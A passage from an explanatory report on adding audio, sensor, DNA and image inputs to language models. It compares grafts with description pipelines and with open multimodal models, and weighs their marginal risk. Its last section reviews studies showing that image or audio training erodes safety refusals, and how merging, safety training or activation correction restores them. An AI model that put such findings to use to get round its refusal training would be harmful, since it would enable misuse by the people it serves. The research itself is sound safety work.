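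where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the wrong, missing and added words and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Version 0.7 has a word error rate of 2.28 per cent on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. It also answered 91.8 per cent of the questions in Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, and 97 per cent when it could reason first. The frozen language model evidently works about as well with speech as with text, at least when the words carry everything it needs.

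Khurdula and colleagues used far fewer resources to add audio input to DiffusionGemma, a language model with 26 billion parameters that already accepted images. It generates text by starting with a block of random tokens and revising them all together in about eight steps. They trained a connector and LoRA adapters, with 42 million parameters in total, on one H100 using about 219 hours of recordings. The resulting model has a word error rate of 6.6 per cent on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech. Since the adapters sit inside the language model, the software must switch them off for text-only prompts to be processed as they were originally.

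In their first attempt, they left out the encoder and fed short pieces of raw audio to the connector. The model wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording, and the word error rate stayed near 94 per cent.

With Whisper's encoder in place, training still stalled for thousands of steps. The correction for an audio vector $u_t$ reaches the connector through the attention layers, so its size depends on $\alpha_t$, the share of attention that the vector receives:

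$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} \sim \alpha_t\, W_V^{\top} \delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error traced back from the output and $W_V$ is one of the attention layer's matrices. At the start the audio vectors are random, and the adapters learn to ignore them. Then $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the connector stops receiving corrections.

Khurdula and colleagues solved this by adding an extra loss that bypasses attention. It applies the language model's output layer directly to each of the 188 vectors and measures how well the resulting tokens match the transcript after repeats and blanks are removed. This loss fell from 24 to 8.6 in about 300 steps, and accuracy on recordings not used in training began to rise. The method works because a transcript follows the order of the sound, so it can't be used for image grafts, since a photograph has no such order.

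### Sounds that are not words

The encoder may cause the neglect of tone and background noise, since Whisper learned from transcripts. Jo and colleagues tested this by joining five frozen encoders to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Two were versions of Whisper. The other three had learned to compress recordings and reconstruct them, which requires keeping details that a transcript leaves out.

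| Encoder | Vectors per second | Word error rate (%) | Emotion | Sound captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Small | 50 | 7.05 | 0.462 | 0.847 |
| Whisper-Tiny | 50 | 8.84 | 0.444 | 0.685 |
| DAC-VAE | 25 | 20.46 | 0.400 | 0.235 |
| EnCodec | 75 | 20.80 | 0.393 | 0.259 |
| WavTokenizer | 40 | 33.61 | 0.356 | 0.325 |

The emotion score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, which keeps common emotions from dominating. F1 combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of actual cases it found. The caption score measures overlap with human-written captions.

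The Whisper encoders did better on every task, including those with sounds other than speech. This resembles the results for images, where encoders that had learned from text were easier to connect to language models. But the five audio encoders differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

The better encoders didn't solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues trained a probe on Whisper-Small's output. Across 15 tasks, the probe averaged 83.3 per cent accuracy, while the complete model chose the right option only 38.1 per cent of the time. On a set of musical notes, the probe scored 97 per cent and the model 14 per cent. Probes on the language model's last layer could still recover the information, so neither the connector nor the language model's layers had destroyed it.

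Jo and colleagues then retrained only the rows of the output layer that belong to the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 numbers per task. Accuracy on six tasks rose by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder. This is good evidence about where the information fails to get through, but it is a limited fix, because retraining those rows amounts to training a small classifier for each task and doesn't help with open questions about a recording.

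### Heart traces, sleep and movement

A motion sensor or heart monitor produces a long list of numbers. A language model can in principle read them as text, but the length of the list makes this difficult. Ten seconds of a standard heart trace, with twelve channels and 100 readings per second in each, comes to about 80,000 text tokens. *OpenTSLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning even a small model on such prompts takes over 100 gigabytes of memory per example.

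The system cuts each channel into short patches, as an image encoder does with a photograph, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder expects values between −1 and 1, so the system rescales every recording first. Rescaling would make a resting pulse and a racing one look alike, so the system adds the original average and spread to the prompt as text.

They built two versions. One inserts the vectors into the prompt and retrains the language model with LoRA, and the other keeps the language model frozen and adds cross-attention layers. They also tried the frozen version with Chronos-2, an existing time-series encoder trained to forecast, and trained only the connecting parts. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, each for the best of several small language models.

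| | Motion: 8 activities | Sleep: 5 stages | Heart traces: questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 68,542 | 7,434 | 159,313 |
| Readings as text, language model retrained | 60.4 | 9.1 | out of memory |
| Plot of the signal, image model retrained | 44.0 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| New encoder, language model retrained | 65.4 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| New encoder, language model frozen | 65.4 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
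| Chronos-2, language model frozen | 67.6 | 68.3 | 41.9 |

Freezing the language model reduced performance only slightly when a good encoder was available. On the heart traces, the frozen version was better even without Chronos-2, partly because twelve channels of inserted vectors use up the space in the prompt. Plotting the signal and giving the plot to a model that accepts images was a poor substitute, although it requires no new encoder.

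The accuracy of the written explanations is harder to judge. GPT-4o wrote the training explanations after seeing a plot and the correct answer, but it did badly when it had to work out the answer from the plot. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of the finished system's explanations and judged the reading of the trace correct or partly correct in 92.9 per cent of them. They rated its use of clinical context positively in 85.1 per cent of assessments, but its recognition of patterns in the trace in only 65.5 per cent. Context such as the patient's age arrives as text, so the system did better on the task that doesn't depend on the added trace input.

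Tests that ask a model about heart data also need a blind control, in which the model answers without seeing the data. In the most common type of yes-or-no question in the test set, "no" is the right answer more than twice as often as "yes", and a model can learn that from the wording alone. Scoring above random guessing, which gets 16.5, therefore doesn't show that the model used the heart data.

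SensorLM, a 2025 system for data from wearable devices, is sometimes listed alongside OpenTSLM. Its developers trained the sensor encoder, text encoder and text decoder themselves instead of adapting an existing language model, so it isn't a graft.

### DNA and protein sequences

Biologists have trained large encoders on DNA much as others have trained language models on text. *BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) connects one of these encoders to the open language model Qwen3. The encoder stays frozen and produces a vector for each short stretch of the sequence, up to a limit of about 2,000 stretches. A single linear layer maps the vectors into Qwen3's input space, between markers for the start and end of the DNA. Unlike Baseten, Fallahpour and colleagues also trained the language model, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The language model had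 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026).

Fallahpour and colleagues tested whether a model could name the disease that a known genetic variant leads to, given the DNA and a description of the biological pathway. They report that accuracy rose from 88 to 97 per cent. Across all their tests, the average gain over models with only DNA or only text was 15 per cent.

It is doubtful that the DNA produced the gain. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) shuffled the DNA before it reached the encoder and left the text unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 84.7 per cent. When they combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, the model's answer matched the text 97.9 per cent of the time. They tested versions of BioReason from a later study because the original versions hadn't been released, so the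 result doesn't directly refute the 97 per cent figure.

The test set explains much of this. In 1,284 of its 1,449 questions, the accompanying text always goes with the same disease, so a model that has learned which text belongs to which disease can answer them without the DNA. On the other 165, a probe on the DNA vectors was right 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for a predictor that used only the text. Even a model that used all the information the probe found would have gained only about three points on those 165 questions.

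BioReason's written reasoning is not evidence that it used the sequence. One version named the same change of a single DNA letter in all 145 test answers, with or without shuffling. Fang and colleagues then trained the model explicitly to name the change. It got 67.1 per cent right on the test questions, most of which involved DNA from the training set. On DNA it hadn't trained on, it got 14.8 per cent right, compared with 11.1 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

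A language model can make use of an attached DNA encoder when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. ChatNT answers questions about the function of a stretch of DNA, and its prompts include no other information about the sequence. Shuffling the DNA input lowered its accuracy on one such task from 98.8 to 50.2 per cent, which is chance level. Fang and colleagues also found that Prot2Text-V2, which describes proteins, uses its encoder's output. When a protein's name conflicted with its sequence, the description matched the sequence in 97 per cent of cases.

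### A connector from 32 examples

All these systems needed thousands of examples that pair a signal with text. İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025) reduced this to as few as 32 with a method called SEMI, described in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*. SEMI relies on a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network.

They first trained one connector for images, audio and video together, with frozen encoders and a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. Then they trained the hypernetwork to adjust it. The hypernetwork receives a handful of examples, each consisting of an encoder's vector and a matching text, and produces a correction $\delta$ to the first layer of the connector:

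$$W_1' = W_1 + \delta(\text{examples}).$$

The training error measures how well the corrected connector works on other examples of the same kind, and the algorithm adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce that error. For a new kind of signal, the hypernetwork produces a correction from the few examples available, and a short round of ordinary training on the same examples then refines the connector.

Three kinds of signal are too few to learn a general skill from, so İnce and colleagues created more by multiplying an encoder's vectors by a random matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\top}Q = I$, which rotates or reflects them. This changes the numbers in the vectors but preserves the distances between them, since $\lVert Qv - Qw \rVert = \lVert v - w \rVert$, so the relations among the examples stay the same. Each $Q$ in effect gives the hypernetwork a new encoder.

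İnce and colleagues tested SEMI on satellite images, pictures of galaxies, motion data and molecules, none of which had been part of its training. According to their abstract, a connector trained from scratch needs 64 times as much data, or 2,048 examples, to match SEMI with 32. Fine-tuning the shared connector is a fairer comparison, because that connector also benefits from the images, audio and video. For molecules, it needed 512 examples to match SEMI with 32, a factor of 16. For motion data, they report the same factor, with 2,048 examples against 128, but their motion training set has only 1,670 examples, so the factor can't be more than about 13. With about 10,000 molecules, fine-tuning overtook SEMI.

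The scores measure how many words and phrases a description shares with a reference text. A description of a molecule can share most of its phrases with the correct one and still get the chemistry wrong, so "matching" here is a weak standard.

The 32 examples also come only after training the shared connector and the hypernetwork, which together took roughly 770,000 examples of images, audio and video. Both are specific to one language model, so GLM-5.2 would require repeating that training through 744 billion parameters, with almost six times as many examples as Lee and colleagues used for their image connector. This makes sense for a group that wants to add many kinds of signal to the same model, but not for adding one.

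### What limits each kind of graft

To add English transcription, a builder can download both the recordings and the encoder, then spend at most a few thousand dollars on computing. For emotion and other sounds, the training targets limit what a model can learn to recognize. Transcripts are cheap but don't record tone, and someone has to listen to a recording to label it as angry or sarcastic.

The encoder was the main limit on sleep-stage scores. The task had only 7,434 training examples, and replacing the new encoder with Chronos-2 raised the score of every frozen language model by 15 to 17 points. On motion data, which had nine times as many examples, the same replacement had effects ranging from a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain. A larger language model did not help with sleep stages, as the smallest one, with 270 million parameters, gave the best result with Chronos-2. An existing encoder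 can thus make up for scarce paired data, even if its developers trained it for something else.

Generated text can only partly make up for a shortage of data. GPT-4o wrote explanations of about 326,000 recordings for OpenTSLM, but it could do so only because the recordings already came with correct answers. Experts had scored the sleep stages by hand. Privacy makes labelled recordings harder to collect in medicine, and in some fields the recordings themselves are rare.

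In biology, a language model's prior knowledge can help it interpret the data or let it answer without using the data. Cell2Sentence-Scale uses no encoder and describes a cell as a list of gene names, ordered by activity. The 27-billion-parameter version identified the cell type in 44.6 per cent of cases, and the 2-billion version in 36.6 per cent. Fang and colleagues found that the larger version also depended more on the genes that distinguish cell types. BioReason's language model, by contrast, could get most answers from the gene's name. Changing that would require questions that can't be answered without the sequence, rather than more training data of the same kind.

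SEMI eases the shortage of paired data but still needs an encoder already trained for the signal. Training one takes a large amount of raw data, though no text. İnce and colleagues could download encoders for satellite images, motion and molecules. For a sensor that has no encoder, someone has to train one first, and Khurdula and colleagues' 94 per cent error rate is a fair indication of the results without one.

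## What a graft adds to tools that already exist

Someone with a text-only model who wants to ask questions about a photograph has two alternatives to a graft. They can use a separate vision model to describe the photograph to the text model, or download an open model that already accepts images. By late 2026, a graft usually added little that these alternatives didn't already provide.

### Describing the image in words

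The idea of a description pipeline is older than the current grafts. Socratic Models, a 2022 system from Google, already linked existing models by having them exchange text. In the simplest version, a vision model receives the image $x$ and the question $q$ and writes a description $d$. The text model then receives $d$ and $q$ as an ordinary prompt and produces the answer $a$:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{vision}}(d \mid x, q)\; p_{\text{text}}(a \mid d, q).$$

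The image appears only in the first factor, so two photographs with the same description get the same answer. In Baseten's graft, even a small photograph can reach the language model as more than a million numbers, and the model can use all of them at every step of its answer. A description has perhaps a few hundred words, and the vision model writes them before the text model starts on the problem. Exact positions, slight differences in shade and the layout of a crowded screen are hard to put into words. If the vision model makes a mistake, the text model cannot check the description against the image.

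Follow-up questions can recover some of the loss. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a text model with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision model with 7 billion parameters. The text model asks for the details it needs, and the two exchange messages for up to five turns. The vision model, which has the image, then gives the final answer.

The two text models were DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that can't accept images, and GPT-4o with its image input withheld. Because GPT-4o can also take the image directly, it allows a fairly clean comparison between seeing a picture and receiving a description of it.

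| Test | GPT-4o, no image | GPT-4o, one description | GPT-4o, conversation | GPT-4o, image | DeepSeek-R1, no image | DeepSeek-R1, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.9 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 54.8 | 67.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 29.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 36.8 | 57.2 |
| MathVista | 30.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 37.1 | 72.7 |
| MathVision | 28.8 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.6 | 48.5 |

On MMMU-Pro, the image adds 27.3 points to GPT-4o's score and the conversation adds 20.5, about three quarters as much. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures, the conversation adds only about half as much as the image. MathVista is an exception, because the small vision model scores 65.1 there on its own, nearly as high as GPT-4o.

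Most of the benefit comes from the first description. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scores 8.4 points lower with a single description than with the image. Further questions recover 1.6 of those points, and they add between 0.6 and 1.8 points on the other tests. Gains this small could partly be chance, and some of the improvement may come from letting the vision model give the final answer.

One exam question, which asks for the family of a plant in a botanical drawing, shows that a description can be enough. On its own, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified long, narrow leaves and wrongly answered "grasses". In the pipeline, it described the same leaves but added that the plant probably grew in or near water. GPT-4o, which had learned from text that sedges often grow in such places, chose the right family without seeing the drawing. But on a sizeable group of MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-4o answers correctly from the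 image and the pipeline does not, often because the vision model misread a detail or left it out of its description.

Huang and colleagues trained the vision model on 12,145 simulated conversations about charts and diagrams, in which GPT-4o played both roles. They generated up to eight conversations per question and dropped every question for which none reached the right answer, typically because the picture was too complex or abstract to describe. They didn't filter the test questions this way, but exam questions are still a favourable case because much of what matters in a chart or diagram is labels and numbers, which can be put into words. Judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera would probably be much harder from a description.

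The training made little difference on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 49.9 per cent with the trained vision model and 49.1 with the untrained one. A pipeline can therefore work without training. It also works with models whose weights are secret, because the two models exchange only text. The vision model is also easy to replace. With Lingshu-7B, which specialises in medical images, DeepSeek-R1's score on the medical part of MMMU-Pro rose from 36.0 to 58.7 per cent. Lingshu-7B scored 35.0 per cent by itself.

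Baseten's GLM-5.2 graft scored about the same on MMMU-Pro as DeepSeek-R1's 57.2 per cent the year before, although the graft's language model does better than DeepSeek-R1 even without images. The two experiments used different settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to think that the graft gets more out of exam pictures than a description would. The case for a pipeline is stronger still for DeepSeek V4 Flash. umans-ai lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 58.6 per cent on MMMU, four points above its own graft of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model about forty times as large. Using the small model to describe images for DeepSeek V4 Flash would probably give better results on this kind of test than using the graft.

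### Open models that already accept images

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest text-only open model in autumn 2026. Its page, *zai-org/GLM-5.3*, lists it for text generation. Several open models with image input scored close to it on Artificial Analysis's general index. The August scores below come from two Chinese news reports, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) and 钛媒体's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.3-Flash*, and the October scores come from Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026).

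| Open-weight model | Inputs | Index in August | Index in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | text | 60 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | text, images | 60 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | text, images | 57 | – |
| Muse Spark Open | text, images, video, audio | – | 39 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both dropped about 15 points between the two months, evidently because Artificial Analysis changed its scale, so only scores in the same column are comparable. In both months, the best text-only model and the best model with image input had equal or nearly equal scores.

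In June, however, Artificial Analysis had ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models, so Baseten's July graft gave image input to the strongest open model available. This advantage lasted about a month. umans-ai was already using Kimi K3's encoder in early August, and on 26 August Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, the first GLM-5 model with built-in image input. 钛媒体 reports that it is more capable than GLM-5.2. It has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2, and *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash* lists its licence as MIT.

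Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two linked Apple desktop computers. gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) lists video and audio among its inputs. The 2026 grafts of GLM and DeepSeek models accept neither. The same site reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 120 billion parameters, runs on a single DGX Spark, whereas CosmicRaisins needed four for Baseten's graft.

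DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a main network of 552 billion parameters and another 196 billion in lookup tables. DeepSeek's technical report (2026) describes an encoder trained from scratch and a language model trained on images from the start of pre-training. DeepSeek reports that the model beats Kimi K3 at visual reasoning and at reading professional charts but clearly trails the largest closed models. vLLM notes that DeepSeek updated the weights on 17 October and reported further gains on visual tests.

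*ResVision* (2026), a study of better ways to resize and inspect images, provides independent figures. Without these improvements, DeepSeek V4.1 scored 87.8 per cent on MathVision and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 84.9. The pipeline with DeepSeek-R1 had reached 48.5 a year earlier, though much of the difference probably comes from stronger mathematical reasoning. The two newer models scored only 33.5 and 40.5 per cent on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles. These scores rose to 59.4 and 68.2 with the study's method and a setup that let the models inspect the image in several steps. The models that a graft competes with can therefore improve after their release.

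There are still practical reasons to prefer a graft. Aleinikov calculates that an eight-bit GLM-5.3 fits on eight H200 processors, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs more than eight of the larger B200s. Licences also differ. Companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open and have more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement with Meta, and Kimi K3's licence has a similar threshold. An organisation that already runs GLM-5.3 and likes its programming ability can add a connector at almost no cost. These advantages in cost and convenience matter more to a business than to a person with a single harmful task in mind, who can rent a machine and ignore a licence.

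### Where direct image input matters

Unlike a model giving a short answer to an exam question about one picture, an agent that operates a computer has to look at the screen again after every action, and its next step may depend on a detail that a text description would leave out. DeepSeek gives the examples of office work and web design, where the model writes a page, looks at a screenshot and corrects what is wrong. In a pipeline, the vision model would have to detect that a button overlaps a heading, possibly without knowing what the page should look like. Meta had Muse Spark Open operate a video editor, go through the footage frame by frame and crop the best moments. Describing every frame in enough detail for another model to choose the crop would be slow and probably inaccurate. a480 built its graft for browser agents, which also have to keep looking at the screen as they work.

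DeepSeek's model card for the experimental vision version of V4 Flash, reproduced by Unsloth, comes closest to directly measuring what a graft adds. It compares that version with the text-only model of 31 July on agent tasks that include images.

| Test | Text-only version | Vision version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApexBench, first attempt | 26.2 | 36.5 | +10.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 27.3 | +2.1 |

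The text-only version ignored the images and received no descriptions of them. The comparison therefore shows how much image input adds over no information about the images. A pipeline that supplied text descriptions would probably close part of the gap. If it closed three quarters, as it did for GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, direct input would add less than three points over the pipeline on ApexBench. The images in agent tasks are harder to describe than exam pictures, so the figure may well be higher, but DeepSeek didn't test this.

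DeepSeek's further training also raised most scores on text-only tests, by up to 5.6 points and by 2.6 on average, so image input isn't the only difference between the versions. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is smaller than that average, so it isn't evidence that image input helps. The gain on ApexBench is too large to explain in the same way, because almost five points would remain even if further training accounted for 5.6.

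A graft might not gain those points, because its language model stays frozen, whereas DeepSeek's model learned to use images during further training. Nobody has published ApexBench scores for a480's or umans-ai's graft.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models before release. They note that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. If the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, they consider its marginal risk minimal. They would scale testing to the result, from the most intensive for a model that exceeds the best closed models to lighter measures for one well below them.

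The same reasoning applies to a graft, with the two substitutes as the baseline. For a task $k$, let $g_k$ be the success rate of the graft, $s_k$ that of the best description pipeline and $o_k$ that of the best open model with built-in image input. The graft then adds

$$m_k = \max\big(0,\; g_k - \max(s_k, o_k)\big).$$

This measures added ability. Added risk also depends on how much harm the task can do and whether the models refuse it.

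On MMMU-Pro, $m_k$ has always been zero, because Kimi K2.6 was available before GLM-5.2 and scores more than 20 points above the GLM-5.2 graft. If the July graft added anything, it was on tasks that require both reading images and an ability in which GLM-5.2 was ahead, such as long programming jobs. One example would be an agent that has to find a bug in a program from screenshots. Baseten tested its grafts only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how much the graft added on such tasks.

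A graft therefore matters most when the strongest open model lacks a modality and a description of the input would leave out details the task requires. GLM-5.2 met the first condition for several weeks in the summer of 2026. A graft adds very little once an equally capable open model accepts the same input, as was already the case when Baseten published its GLM-5.3 connector in October.

Substitutes for an encoder can be weaker for audio and sensor data than for images. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and in the OpenTSLM experiments a plotted heart trace worked poorly in place of an encoder. Few general-purpose open models read such signals directly, so an audio or sensor graft may add more than another image graft, even if the language model is weaker.

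Whether the baseline should include closed models is open to dispute. A closed model may have the same ability as an open one, but its provider can monitor requests and block accounts. That makes it less useful to someone who intends harm, so treating the two as equivalent makes the open release look safer than it is. This objection has less force for image grafts, since the models they compete with are open too.

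Timing is another difficulty because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do after others modify it. Any comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models in June would have assessed it without image input.

The most serious objection, which Tse and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that each release can look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. The comparison contributes to this because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of twenty releases raises the risk by 3 per cent over the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little, yet the risk ends up about 81 per cent higher, since $1.03^{20} \approx 1.81$. The numbers are invented, but nothing in the method would stop such a series.

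Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If Kimi K3 is already available, withholding a connector for GLM-5.3 protects almost nobody. This is a good argument about a single decision, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. For grafts, that review would have to include other companies' releases, because a graft combines parts from several companies.

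## Whether refusals survive the graft

A language model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, mostly with written examples. If a builder adding a new kind of input retrains the language model along with the connector, the model's answers to any request can change, even one in plain text. If the builder keeps the language model frozen, as in the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash grafts, it responds to text-only requests as before, but it may or may not refuse harmful requests that come with an image or as speech.

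Researchers usually measure the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate measures how readily a model complies with such requests, and different tests are needed to measure its ability to carry them out.

### Retraining the language model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), a different group from Baseten's Lee and colleagues, ran the founding experiment in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They added image input to Llama-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained text model from Meta. They followed LLaVA's two-stage procedure, which trains all the language model's parameters in the second stage, and kept the image encoder frozen.

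Harmful training examples could have caused a loss of refusals by themselves, so the researchers first removed every example whose text a safety classifier rated unsafe and every image that a second filter flagged.

The harmful-compliance rate still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent on text requests, and it reached 96.2 per cent on requests with images. The difference between the last two figures doesn't measure the effect of the images, because the image tests contain different requests. The original model couldn't accept images, so there is no earlier image score to compare with.

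The model kept its other text abilities, averaging 51.4 per cent both before and after on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. A builder who checked only such benchmarks would have noticed nothing wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another text model, Vicuna 7B, its rate on text requests rose from 11.6 to 58.7 per cent.

They also tried freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2's 32 layers, which earlier work had linked to refusals. Freezing them during image training lowered the rate on text requests from 58.6 to 41.3 per cent, while freezing the layers before or after them did not help. On image requests the rate fell only from 97.3 to 91.5 per cent. Protecting a model's refusals in text evidently does much less to protect them when an image is present.

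Audio models can lose refusals in the same way. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions and answers, with the audio encoders frozen. They trained on random samples of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of one collection, then tested the models on harmful spoken requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance before (%) | After training on random samples (%) |
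|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9 to 32.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 to 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 to 12.3 |

The damage varies a lot, and in one Kimi-Audio run the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell. Roh and colleagues conclude from the models' internal vectors that the retrained models still recognise harmful requests but no longer respond by refusing. A written safety instruction in the prompt brought the compliance rate close to zero, which suggests that the models could still refuse.

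Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals doesn't need a graft. Roh and colleagues cite earlier work that undid a model's safety training for less than $200. Losing refusals by accident matters more to developers who want to keep them, such as a company that adds image input to a customer service system. Anyone who further trains umans-ai's DeepSeek graft, including its language model, should expect its refusals to change and should test them again.

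### Repairs and their price

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried several ways to restore refusals. The table gives their results for Llama-2, in per cent. Image accuracy is the average of three multiple-choice tests.

| Version | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, images | Harmless questions refused | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| After image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
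| Safety examples mixed into image training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety training after image training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Merged model | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 61.6 |

Mixing safety examples into the image training repaired most of the damage for image requests but little of it for text. Separate safety training afterwards worked for both. The model then refused 73.2 per cent of harmless test questions, slightly more than the 68.0 per cent the original model refused. The test consists of questions that only look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, so a model that refuses most of them may still answer ordinary questions.

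The clearer drawback is that image accuracy fell from 64.3 to 42.3 per cent. Nearly all of the fall came from one test, where the score dropped from 61.2 to 2.0 per cent. Each question in that test has two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Losing the ability to interpret images would not push the score so far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form or begun to refuse the questions. Its scores on the other two tests fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points.

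Reinforcement learning from preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gave intermediate results on Tulu-2, a relative of Llama-2. Training on text preferences alone lowered the model's rate of complying with harmful text requests from 64.7 to 40.9 per cent, but left the rate for images at 90.8 per cent. Adding preferences that included images lowered the rates to 19.5 per cent for text and 14.0 per cent for images, but the share of harmless questions refused rose from 14.4 to 42.0 per cent. More text-only safety training is therefore a poor way to fix refusals that fail on images.

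Merging combines two finished models by averaging their weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues took the model with separate safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and a version with extra training on conversations about images, $\theta_{\text{chat}}$. They computed each weight of the merged model as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.4.$$

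Averaging the two models' weights works only if the models have the same structure and, in practice, a common ancestor, so that a given weight has a similar function in both. The averaging takes almost no computing, although someone has to train both models first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, image training took only about six hours on four H100 processors, and safety training about one.

The merged Llama-2 refused harmful requests as reliably as the safety-trained model and kept most of its image accuracy. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same tests they report, so the results are probably somewhat too favourable. Merging worked less well with Vicuna. The merged model still complied with only about 1 per cent of harmful requests and refused 31.1 per cent of harmless questions, close to the original's 27.3 per cent, but its image accuracy fell from 61.1 to 49.4 per cent.

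None of this applies directly to a graft with a frozen language model. The language model's weights are the same in every version, so averaging and safety training could change only the connector.

### Why an image can weaken refusals learned from text

Safety training teaches a model to refuse in response to certain kinds of text. An image adds vectors that never occurred in that training. Through attention, these also change the vectors for the words that follow, so the model may no longer process a harmful request in the form it learned to refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) set out this explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and a related model.

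The researchers took 1,110 harmful requests that make sense without a picture and paired each with a harmless image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5 per cent of the requests with the image, 1.9 per cent without it, and 5.5 per cent when a written caption replaced it. With a blank image the rate was still 56.9 per cent, so the effect hardly depended on what the image showed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues measured a harmful-compliance rate of 58.7 per cent for the same model on text. Their requests and judges were different, and this alone made the model look safe on text in one study but not in the other. Rates from separate studies therefore can't be compared, and to measure the effect of an image, researchers have to compare rates on the same requests.

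Liu and colleagues then looked at the last layer's vector for the final token of each prompt, which the model uses to begin its answer. Prompts with images and prompts without them formed separate clusters. They describe the effect of an image as a shift,

$$h(x, \text{img}) = h^*(x, \text{img}) + \alpha\,\big[h(x, \text{img}') - h(x)\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector for the request alone, $\text{img}'$ is a meaningless image and $h^*$ is the vector the model would ideally have. The bracket measures what the mere presence of an image does. Correcting the model's vectors for this shift while it ran reduced unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 per cent, and accuracy on a science test fell by only two points.

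This is good evidence that the model had kept its ability to refuse, but weaker evidence about what caused the problem. The correction comes from the model's vectors for harmful requests, nearly all of which it refuses when there is no image. $h(x)$ may therefore contain the coming refusal as well as the general difference between text and images, and adding a refusal would work whatever the cause.

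Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested the explanation without any safety data. They first compared several vision models and found that those with a larger gap between image and text vectors gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.78 when they measured the gap after connector training. With only about five models, a correlation of this size could be chance. Their experiment is more informative. While training the connector, they added a penalty for the distance between each image vector $v_a$ and each text vector $t_b$:

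$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2.$$

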